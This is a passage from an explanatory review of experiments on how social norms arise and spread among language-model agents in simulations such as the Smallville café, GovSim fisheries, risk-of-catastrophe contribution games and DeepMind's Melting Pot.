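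The norms were also common in the models' training data, so the agents may not have learned them from Abigail. If she had persuaded the whole café to adopt an unfamiliar norm, such as humming before ordering, it would be much clearer that the norm had come from her.

The most important missing comparison is a run without the norm modules. Tamara's complaint suggests that some of the story might have happened anyway. Ordinary agents start without norms, so she probably spoke up because of her biography, using Smallville's normal conversation system. It is unknown whether Carlos would have remembered the complaint the next day without a module to turn it into a norm and add it to his plans. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that settings this rich make it hard to separate the causes of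 a norm from incidental detail.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much norm prompts can do by themselves. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that architectures like CRSEC show agents following norms but reveal little about whether norms arise from within a group. They had 12 agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round, an agent receives ten tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which grows by 60% before the group divides it equally. The game is a social dilemma because each contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the giver.

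In some conditions, the program privately asked each agent after every round what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable, then included the answers in that agent's later prompts. These are roughly the expectations that make up a norm on Bicchieri's account. Without discussion, the questions raised the average contribution by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Discussion without the questions raised it by 2.3 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 for Mistral 7B and 0.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the Qwen increase could be due to chance. Adding discussion to the questions did not reliably raise contributions further for any model.

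Prompts about norms can therefore change behaviour without any conversation, and they can also hide the effect conversation would have had alone. Even the condition without questions included such a prompt, since the standing instructions told every agent that it might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group". The agents also ended up agreeing more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable, which contributions alone would not have shown.

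These figures come from small models in a simple game, so they don't carry over to CRSEC, but they do show that the comparison it lacks could have mattered a great deal. "Diffusion" seems a better word than "emergence" for most of what happened in the café, because a few agents started with norms and a system designed to spread norms passed them on to others. Wynn and colleagues have since designed a stricter test that adds or removes parts of a norm-inference module while agents face unfamiliar norms, such as having to use a made-up word.

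### Punishing the punishers

In CRSEC, an agent that breaks a norm risks only a verbal reprimand. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave agents a way to punish one another but no modules for storing or spreading norms. They adapted a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was interested in metanorms, or norms about enforcing other norms. His example was punishing people who don't punish a cheat.

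Each of seven GPT-4 agents either takes a test, for about 50 points, or cheats, for about 30 points more. Everyone then learns who cheated, and the agents take turns speaking. A speaker can give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another agent. Each agent's instructions include scores out of 7 for its boldness and vengefulness.

The abstract reports that agents developed Axelrod's metanorm and punished those who failed to punish cheats, but the results describe something closer to a norm against enforcement. In two of the ten rounds with bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated, and the others punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disrupting order.

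This is better evidence of emergence than anything in the café, because no instruction described such a norm and the agents had to arrive at it through discussion. But it is still weak evidence, because it comes from only two rounds and the agents, who were cheating, had a selfish reason to protect the practice.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) wrote Axelrod's metanorm into the instructions for agents in Smallville. Using CRSEC's code, they had eight agents meet in groups of four and split the bill, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed part of its cost on to the others. "Moralists" ordered the cheap meal and punished anyone who ordered the expensive one, as well as anyone who failed to punish that choice. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them.

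When the researchers let the model decide how much the punisher and the target lost from a punishment, reluctant cooperators took over. They died out when the target lost three or six times as much as the punisher. The researchers ran each combination of starting group and losses only once. Agents switched strategies by a formula rather than through persuasion. After each meal, the formula compared an agent's score with that of another agent chosen at random, and an agent two points behind had an 88% chance of copying the other's strategy.

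## Shared fisheries and pastures: restraint as a norm in commons simulations

Unlike the café, where the smoking ban had campaigners from the first morning, a commons simulation has no campaigners. A few agents share a common-pool resource, such as a lake full of fish, and researchers watch whether they hold back enough to sustain it. Agents that do hold back may have discovered the limit from the rules of the game or from experience, or they may have negotiated it aloud. The model may also have learned restraint from its training text, in which overfishing is a well-known mistake. The number of fish left in the lake doesn't show which of these happened, so the most useful experiments remove one of these possible sources of restraint.

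### A lake with 100 tons of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known simulation of this kind. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in one lake for up to twelve months. At the start of each month, each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once. A scripted "mayor" then announces every agent's catch in a group chat, where the agents discuss it. Each agent writes notes for itself, which appear in its later prompts.

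Whatever is left in the lake then doubles, up to 100 tons. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and H(t) is the total catch, then

h(t+1) = min(100, 2[h(t) − H(t)]),

and the lake is dead once the stock falls below 5. The sustainability threshold, f(t), is the most the group can take without leaving less for next month. Formally, it is the largest x for which 2[h(t) − x] ≥ h(t), which is half the stock. From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each.

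Even small excesses can empty the lake quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the stock before each harvest is 100, 80, then 40 tons, and the third harvest empties the lake. At 11 tons each, the stock is 100, 90, 70, then 30 tons, and the fourth harvest empties it, because the drop in stock doubles each month. A group that notices early can recover just as quickly. From 80 tons, one month at 6 tons each brings the lake back to 100.

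The instructions contain nearly all of this. They give the lake's capacity, the doubling, a worked example and the price of fish, and they describe each agent's goal as a high income over many months. They leave out the ten-ton limit, the number of months and any rule about how much anyone ought to catch. An agent can therefore find the limit without watching the others, by halving the lake's capacity and dividing by five. The limit is a fact about payoffs, as is the longer route to the bus stop in the example of the café with two doors.

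Convention could still determine how a group stays under the limit. Equal shares, a safety margin or fishing in turns would all work. In one GPT-4 group that had caught 49 tons, an agent warned that they were close to the limit, and another proposed a collective limit of 40. The lake's arithmetic doesn't require 40 in particular, so an agreement on it would be the closest thing to a convention in this game.

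GovSim has two other scenarios with the same numbers. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock they bring eats one hectare. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water.

### The same sum in three settings

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Eleven of the sixteen models never got a group through twelve months, and they usually exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successful groups out of 15, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. These models are now several generations old and their failure rates are out of date, but the pattern of their successes is still informative.

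GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in all five runs, the pasture in none and the river in one. Claude 3 Opus preserved the lake in three runs, the pasture in four and the river in none. A group that had calculated the limit should have preserved all three, since the limit is the same in each. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas a shepherd has to connect flocks with grass. The models may instead have already known the lesson about overfishing, but Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which made the problem famous, is about a pasture, so a model repeating that lesson should have done well there too.

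Piatti and colleagues also gave the models separate problems, 150 for each skill, to test what they could work out. In some, the model had to choose its own catch for a given stock, with no group to talk to. In others, it had to state the largest catch per person that would keep the stock from shrinking. The table compares GPT-4o's answers with its results in the full game.

| Scenario | Groups that lasted twelve months | Average months with talk | Average months without talk | Sustainable catch when choosing alone | Correct limit when asked for it |
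|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 12 | 12 | 53% | 100% |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 27% | 93% |
| River | 2 of 5 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 9% | 73% |

GPT-4o could usually calculate the limit when asked, but it often exceeded the limit when choosing a catch. Being asked how much it would take did not seem to prompt it to do the calculation.

Talking helped, though less uniformly than the paper's summary suggests. Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models whose groups survived most often. The share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points, but groups lasted only about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on survival varied by model and scenario. GPT-4o's groups kept their lakes from collapsing for a full year without chat, but in the river scenario they lasted less than three months without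 it and more than nine with it. Fishery groups using Qwen-110B, an open model from Alibaba, lasted longer without chat (10.2 months against 6.6).

The agents in these conversations could punish each other only in words, and they rarely did. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to categorise the agents' remarks, and it classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as either punishing someone or making excuses. A mild rebuke could have been counted as negotiation, which included expressing disagreement, and one of the researchers agreed with only 72% of the labels in a sample of 100. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a norm requires members who will punish breaches. By that standard, most of these groups had an agreement but not much of a norm.

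### "What if everybody does that?"

Piatti and colleagues suspected that most models failed to think through what happens when everyone is greedy. They borrowed a test from moral philosophy called universalization, which asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone fishes more than F tons, the fish population will shrink next month. The program filled in the correct F, which is 10 for a full lake. Across the models they tried, groups lasted four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied every lake in the first month, kept fish in all five lakes for the full year.

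The sentence states the limit, so an agent that reads it no longer has to discover the limit itself. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of being told the number.

A later replication suggests that the number in the universalization sentence mattered a great deal. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, three runs each, and the same models succeeded and failed as before. Among the new models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake at once because all five agents took 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. With the universalization sentence in memory, all five took exactly 10 tons in every month of every run. The model seems to have shared equally from the start and lacked only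 the right total to share. It may also have simply treated the number, F, as an instruction. A version of the sentence that asked the moral question without giving the number would help to distinguish these explanations.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which five housemates had to clear away rubbish, at some personal sacrifice, before it made the house unlivable. The two versions were mathematically equivalent, but of the eleven models that played both, eight kept the house livable in every run, while only three sustained the lake in every run. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, which never happened in the fishery and which the models presumably picked up from text about household chores. The difference may instead reflect a tendency to name middling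 numbers, such as 20 out of 100, which would ruin the lake but keep the house clean.

Either way, the models had learned something in training that suited one setting and not the other. It did not depend much on language. Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery simulation into Japanese, hoping that text from a more collectivist culture would encourage cooperation, but the results barely changed.

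### A greedy newcomer

The GovSim experiment that comes closest to testing norm uptake adds an outsider to an established group. Four GPT-4o agents first shared the resource for three months. Their instructions describe them as locals who care about their village. A fifth agent then joined with no record of those months. Its instructions describe a newcomer who wants to expand a fishing business, knows little about the village's traditions, does not care whether any fish remain and is willing to break the rules.

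In an exchange that Piatti and colleagues published, the newcomer, Luke, caught 40 tons in a month when the whole group caught 80. John, a local, said in the chat that he was concerned about Luke's 40 tons and asked whether he would consider adjusting. Luke admitted he had been aggressive and suggested a meeting to plan sustainable fishing. In a run that the researchers single out as going well, the newcomer's catches fell in the following months.

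All five fishery groups lasted the full year with the newcomer, but none of the pasture or river groups did. The pasture groups lasted 4.4 months on average, compared with 6.6 for ordinary GPT-4o groups, and the river groups lasted 3.4 months, compared with 9.2. The pasture and river groups therefore collapsed at about the time the newcomer arrived.

The order of events probably explains much of the damage. Each month's discussion comes after the harvest, so a newcomer makes its first catch before anyone has spoken to it. If four locals take 10 tons each from a full lake and the newcomer takes the remaining 60, the game ends before anyone can object. Luke left 20 tons, which was enough for the lake to recover, so the discussion could still make a difference.

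This is weak evidence that the newcomer inferred a norm. John named the problem, the mayor had announced every catch, and Luke's own instructions contained the regrowth rule, so there was little left to infer. Luke may also have changed his mind partly out of the agreeableness that Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville. Because the newcomer was both ignorant and greedy, we can't tell from the experiment which trait caused the collapses. A polite newcomer with no memory of the first three months would have been a useful comparison. For the fishery, even the harm to the group is unclear, because the published baseline matches GPT-4-turbo's ordinary results and not GPT-4o's.

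Curvo and colleagues came closer to that comparison by accident. They placed GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes without being prompted to, among agents running on stronger models. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the single GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek agent pointed this out and suggested 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to stick to 10 "if everyone else does the same", which closely matches the kind of conditional preference that Bicchieri puts at the centre of a norm. All three groups with this mix lasted twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, one group in three lasted that long. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish were usually gone after the first harvest.

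Four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent did much worse than the DeepSeek mixture, lasting only 3.7 months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect record. The agents may have adopted ten tons each as a norm without the reason for it, and so kept to it even when the lake could no longer sustain it. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20 in the first month, the lake refills only to 80 tons, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. If everyone then keeps to 10, the stock goes from 100 to 80, 60 and 20 tons, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. The published averages are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The DeepSeek agents took less than their usual share when the lake was low.

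### A lake whose workings are hidden

Gupta and colleagues object that GovSim makes restraint too easy to calculate, and that a model may have met such games in training. Real fishers rarely know exactly how next year's stock depends on today's catch. In their version, ten villagers choose an effort between 0 and 1, and each catches α × effort × R fish, where R is the stock and α is a fixed efficiency. If R⁺ fish remain after the harvest, next round's stock is

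R⁺ + r R⁺ (1 − R⁺/K),

with room for K = 300 fish. The lake produces the largest surplus when half full. With r = 0.2, the "harsh" lake, that surplus is 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per villager. With r = 0.6, the "rich" lake, it is 45, or 4.5 per villager.

The prompts contain none of this. Each villager knows how many fish it must eat per round and that it dies if its payoff falls below zero. It can also see the others' past efforts and payoffs, but not how the payoffs are determined.

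In each round, every villager chooses its effort, and the program works out the catches and deducts what each villager eats. Each villager may then punish one other, which takes a fixed amount from the target and something from the punisher too. Next, each villager rewrites a one-line personal strategy and proposes a policy for the whole village. The villagers then vote on the proposals, and the wording of the winning proposal goes into everyone's prompts for the next round.

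The design also includes imitation of successful peers. Gupta and colleagues first built a version with simple rule-following agents, in which agent i copies agent k's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i))), where P_i and P_k are their payoffs and δ sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects that probability. Instead of using a formula, the language-model agents see who is doing well and can take that into account when they rewrite their strategies.

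Gupta and colleagues used the rule-following agents to check the simulation against what is known about people. Cooperation faded faster once they switched punishment off in round 15. Altruistic groups lasted longer on the harsh lake, while mixed groups did best on the rich one, where too much restraint led to starvation. These checks support the design of the fishery but not the use of language models as stand-ins for people, since no language model took part. In the published parameters, the cost of punishing is zero, although the theory is about costly punishment, and the selfish agents punish more often, although the text describes them as punishing less.

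The researchers tested the language models on both lakes with altruistic and selfish starting strategies. An altruistic villager might begin with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Take as much as you can before others do". Some groups were half altruistic and half selfish. Each of the seven models played ten runs per condition, and a run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the lake collapsed or a villager starved.

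On the harsh lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic, as the rule-following agents had, while the smaller ones collapsed early however they started. On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better there when they started out selfish, because their altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. A model's training evidently mattered more than the attitude set in its prompt, since the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time on the rich lake and the mix of altruists and egoists for only 2%.

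Some villages also seem to have discovered a limit by experience. In the examples that Gupta and colleagues published, a DeepSeek-R1 village and a GPT-4o village both began by recommending full effort. The DeepSeek village had cut its recommendation to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o village went to 0.9, then 0.8, and then 0.6 by round 30. The prompts never mention 0.6, and the villagers could not have derived it from the regrowth rule, which they had never seen. They must have found it by trying an effort level and watching their payoffs. This is only one example from each of two models, but it is the best evidence from any of these fisheries that agents can find a limit this way.

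However, each villager received the policy in writing. To test how much that mattered, the researchers removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups that could neither see their peers' success nor vote on a policy lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could see their peers but not vote lasted 17.6. Groups that could vote but not see their peers lasted 27.1, though this average combines 16.7 rounds for GPT-4o with 32.3 for the other two models. Learning from others' example, which is how a newcomer would have to pick up an unannounced norm, thus added very little, while a shared rule printed in the prompt added a lot for some models. Under selfish starting strategies, watching successful neighbours could do harm, because the villager with the most fish in a given week is often the one depleting the lake.

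### Laws that the agents write themselves

The rules are even more explicit in GovSim-SelfGovern. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets the five agents of the GovSim fishery pass laws written as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, fine agents who exceed the cap, move fish between members and a common treasury, or expel a member. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the world and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law then runs automatically every month.

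Rehm made survival harder by requiring each agent to have seven tons a month, from its catch or its savings, or drop out for good. Half of the groups played without laws, so the study also provides some of the newest results on the basic fishery. The table gives the number of groups, out of five, in which the lake lasted twelve months and nobody starved.

| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
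| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 |

None of these models is among the strongest current ones, and they played with extended reasoning switched off, but their results show that newer models can still manage a shared resource badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lost the lake after 2.6 months on average. Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished and their lakes always lasted the year, but fewer than two of the five agents were still alive at the end because the others had not caught enough to eat. GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record also looks less like good management when the size of its catch is considered. Its groups used exactly 70% of what the lake could yield and divided it equally. Each agent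 therefore got seven tons per month, just enough to survive, when the lake would have supported ten.

With laws, the overall success rate rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. The evidence for this improvement is moderate. A difference that large would arise by chance 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm ran six, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. The improvement is also weak evidence that agents adopted a norm. By default, the program confiscates any catch above a legal cap, so the cap limits even agents that ignore it.

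The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. In the hardest version, its capacity fell from 100 to 56 tons, so the sustainable catch was 28 tons a month, enough for exactly four agents. Every group without laws suffered starvation, and only one in 40 groups with laws avoided it. The agents often drafted laws to expel members but then voted the laws down. Across all versions with laws, 17% of proposals would have expelled someone named on the ballot, and fewer than 2% of those passed.

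How the ballot presented the choice strongly affected the vote. In a controlled replay of one such law, models approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when it named no one and delayed the removal to a later round. Most of those who voted on the delayed version described the removal in their own words, so they had generally understood it. In a separate test with a law that would expel the voter itself, 34% accepted under fatal scarcity. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

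Rehm also tested unequal power by letting one agent, whom no law could expel, enact any valid law without a vote. Six of 40 groups then got through fatal scarcity without starvation, compared with one of 40 under majority rule. That difference could still be due to chance, and the dictators also passed fewer laws than the voting groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of concentrated power. Two gentler changes each saved 11 of 40 groups. With extended reasoning, the 11 groups all avoided starvation by reducing their membership. With 100 units in the treasury at the start, the 11 groups nearly always did so by sharing them out.

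### Paying the fair share whatever the risk

In all of these fisheries, restraint is a good idea, so it is hard to tell an agent that understands the situation from one that is restrained out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the stakes until cooperating became pointless. In their game, restraint means keeping less for oneself. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

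The fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group that cares only about its average payoff should pay when the risk p is higher and keep its money when p is lower.

Four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed close to the fair share at every positive level of risk, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. By contrast, half of the human groups in the original experiment reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

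The four models other than GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when the risk of losing everything was zero. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove a small risk, but paying at zero risk only costs the payer money and protects nobody. Removing moral language from the instructions hardly changed this behavior. When Huynh and colleagues added that the agent's own final payoff was the only thing that mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen paid much less. But Claude and Gemini still paid the fair share at a risk of 10%. Under this added instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the full share at high risk.

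As with GPT-4o's fishing limits, knowing the right answer was not enough to change what the models did. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but they did not adjust their contributions to it.

Huynh and colleagues grouped one model with five scripted partners that always paid the same amount. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what the model paid, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. Claude and Gemini stopped paying once the target was safely met or out of reach. Qwen and Grok often kept paying, and when their partners paid nothing, each wasted more than 11 units on a target the group could no longer reach. Paying nothing from the start would have earned the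 most with such partners, but none of the models did so. That is a harsh standard for the early rounds, when a player is still learning how its partners behave, but a fair one once the outcome is settled.

Equal sharing also proved fragile in groups that mixed models. All-Gemini groups contributed exactly 120 units and never missed the target. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, and groups of one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents could not have predicted this from the first nine rounds, but a small surplus would have protected them.

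For most of these models, then, paying the fair share looks like a default they bring to the game and adjust somewhat to their partners but hardly at all to the stakes. The same may be true of restraint in the fisheries. An experiment could test this by giving agents a lake that refills to 100 tons however much they take. If they still stopped at ten tons each, they would be following a rule they had not learned from the lake or their neighbours.

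## Language models in the Melting Pot games

In the fisheries, an agent names an amount and the program carries out the catch. In Melting Pot, a collection of small game worlds from Google's DeepMind laboratory, players have to walk to every apple they eat, and they learn about one another mainly by watching. An agent there could pick up a custom much as the newcomer to the café would, by watching what the regulars do and how they react. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 of these worlds and more than 250 tests set in them.

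### A familiar world with unfamiliar players

Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world, meaning the map, the objects and the rules by which they change. The background population is a set of players that the researchers prepared. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the background players in the test. If the agents then do badly, unfamiliarity with the substrate is unlikely to be the reason.

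In "visitor mode", the background players outnumber the agents under test. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a common use of this mode is to test whether a visitor can observe and follow the majority's conventions and norms without further training. In "resident mode", the agents under test are the majority, and the test is usually whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar players are present.

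The clearest test of a convention is the substrate Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 players share 348 berry plants in three colours. A berry ripens faster the more plants share its colour, so a field of one colour produces ripe berries three times as fast as an even mix. Any colour works equally well for this, but players can replant berries, and each player gets 2 points for a berry of their preferred colour and 1 for any other. In one scenario, four visitors who prefer red join twelve residents who plant green. The visitors do best to plant green too. If the players eat berries as fast as they ripen, even a player who prefers red gets more than twice as many points from an all-green field as from an even mix.

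Players can also "zap" each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for a while and deducts 10 points. Players can use the beam to punish someone for planting the wrong colour, but they can equally well use it to clear a rival away from the berries.

### The orchard and the river

Most of the work with language models uses two other substrates. In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and each apple is worth a point to whoever eats it. At each step, an empty spot has a 2.5% chance of growing a new apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and zero if there are none. The average wait is 40 steps with three apples nearby and 1,000 with one, and a patch that the players have eaten bare never regrows. A lone player has no reason to take a patch's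 last apple until the game is nearly over, but when there are several players, each has a reason to take it before somebody else does.

In Clean Up, seven players eat apples from an orchard that stops producing when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river means leaving the orchard, so each player would rather someone else did it. Players can also zap each other, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

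Under the game's fixed rules, a bare patch always dies, but a group could respond to this in several ways. It could agree to leave the last apple on each patch, or the last three, or assign every player a patch. The players of Clean Up could take turns at the river or appoint permanent cleaners. If they also zapped anyone who broke the arrangement, they would have a norm. Agapiou and colleagues built customs of this kind into some of the background players. In one Clean Up scenario, four residents clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200, and repeat. Three visitors do well if some of them clean while the residents eat. In other scenarios, the background players clean only while at least two or three others are cleaning.

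However, Melting Pot scores agents on the average points they earn, which doesn't measure whether visitors adopt such customs. In Clean Up, for example, one group of residents cleans for most of the game and never reacts to freeloaders, so the visitors who score best with that group are the ones who profit from the residents' cleaning and never clean themselves.

### An agent designed to learn from punishment

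Before anyone put language models into these worlds, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed a reinforcement-learning agent to learn a group's norms, described in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records disapproval if the agent fires and approval if it doesn't. Every agent receives the full record, including what the potential punisher could see at the time. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to gossip, or to a shared database of which drivers honked at whom.

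Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given player's recent behaviour. Players change colour according to what they have recently done, so one look at a player is enough to make the prediction. The agent also has a built-in motive to punish whatever its classifier predicts the group would punish.

If some early zaps happen to fall on one kind of behaviour, the classifiers learn to predict disapproval of it, the agents zap it more often, and the pattern grows. In two games that required collective effort, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more per agent. The norm that took hold was not always the most useful one available, as one would expect if chance helps determine it. In the poisonous berry experiment, by contrast, the researchers had written the taboo themselves.

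This agent comes close to normative competence in Hadfield's sense, since it detects sanctions, works out what they were for and adjusts. But its designers built it to treat a zap as disapproval, gave it information about every zap in the group, and made it inclined to punish what others punish. A language-model agent in the same worlds would have to infer the meaning of a zap from the few it sees.

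### How a picture becomes text

A Melting Pot player normally receives an 88-by-88-pixel image of an area of 11 by 11 squares, most of it ahead of the player. A language model needs text, so researchers write a program to translate this view into text, and that program can do much of the perception for the model.

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used a program to describe each object to the models in a sentence, with its coordinates, the number of the tree it belonged to and how many apples that tree still had in view. The agent answered with an instruction such as "go to position (9, 20)", and the program worked out the steps. They had also considered a grid of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in it.

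The translation also determines which social facts an agent can learn. The text named any player who took an apple, but when a player zapped another, an onlooker's text gave only the place where "someone was attacked". An onlooker could perhaps have worked out the attacker and victim from where the other players were standing, but learning a norm from the punishment of others would have been difficult for any model.

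In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) measured how much the interface can affect play. They gave a small Qwen model, with four billion weights, a text description and the basic moves, such as turning left or firing the cleaning beam. Its teams ate no apples in either Clean Up or Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, the model chose to fire the beam in 95.8% of its 5,250 answers, often at bare sand, and never turned to face the dirt. The researchers then replaced the basic moves with a menu of things the agent could currently do, such as eating the apple at a certain position, and let a program carry out the choice. Without any training, the same model's teams averaged 76.6 apples in Commons Harvest, but still ate none in Clean Up.

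Scores in these games, whether zero or respectable, may have nothing to do with cooperation. The teams that ate about 77 apples scored respectably but had stripped all six patches by the middle of the game. After Mao and Perrault trained the agents on their team's total, about 2.5 patches survived to the end, but the number of apples eaten rose only to 98. In Clean Up, the trained team split into three eaters, three cleaners and one agent that hardly moved, although nobody had assigned roles. The split involved no sacrifice, because the training rewarded every agent for the apples that any of them ate.

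### The first language-model players

Mosquera and colleagues put three agents into Commons Harvest with six trees and ran each version of the experiment ten times. The agents used the memory and reflection system from Smallville, with GPT-4 choosing the actions and GPT-3.5 handling most of the other tasks. The agents' instructions explained how apples regrow and what happens to a bare patch. An agent hit by another's beam was out of the game for five steps.

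The researchers told some groups to be cooperative and others to be selfish. Groups with no assigned personality earned the most, followed by the selfish groups and then the cooperative ones. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this to differences in how agents used the beam. Agents told to cooperate rarely fired it, apparently because the model interpreted cooperation as not attacking, so they could not stop anyone who was stripping a tree. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A zap temporarily keeps the victim away from the trees whether or not the victim has been overeating, so more zaps could have led to more apples even if no agent was trying to enforce restraint. The personalities made almost no difference to how often agents approached the last apple of a tree.

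Another version tested whether agents would direct punishment at an offender. The researchers told all three agents in advance that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the apple supply. The other two aimed 86% of their successful attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked targets at random. These agents could direct sanctions at an offender, but they had been told who it was. When two agents faced two greedy, aggressive bots without any warning, they had to recognize the threat themselves, and they did not reliably conclude that they had to keep the bots away from the trees. The bots earned more on average, although in half of the runs at least one agent outscored a bot.

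Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, gave a GPT-4 agent an explicit procedure for working out what others are doing. After an encounter, the model writes down a guess about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It then uses each of its best guesses to predict that player's next move. A correct prediction earns the guess a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and the program updates the guess's value V by the rule

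V ← V + 0.3(r − V).

The agent treats a guess as confirmed once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, which lets the agent react quickly when a player changes strategy.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios, which covered three kinds of game: rock-paper-scissors with two or eight players, a shared kitchen, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent outscored every other agent tested in all nine two-player rock-paper-scissors scenarios, six of the eight eight-player ones, and all three kitchen scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma it came first in only five of ten scenarios, and a reinforcement-learning agent did better overall, perhaps because the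 latter wasted fewer steps walking. When partners started by defecting, the language-model agent defected in return until they began to cooperate, and then cooperated too.

This is good evidence that a language-model agent can infer an unannounced pattern from behaviour, at least when it has a procedure for testing its guesses and its prompt contains the rules of the game. As with the café doors, though, an agent can't tell a norm from a habit just by predicting what others do. The same scoring rule could help an agent learn norms if its guesses also predicted how others would react to a breach, but these games gave it little reason to make such guesses.

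### People in the same orchard

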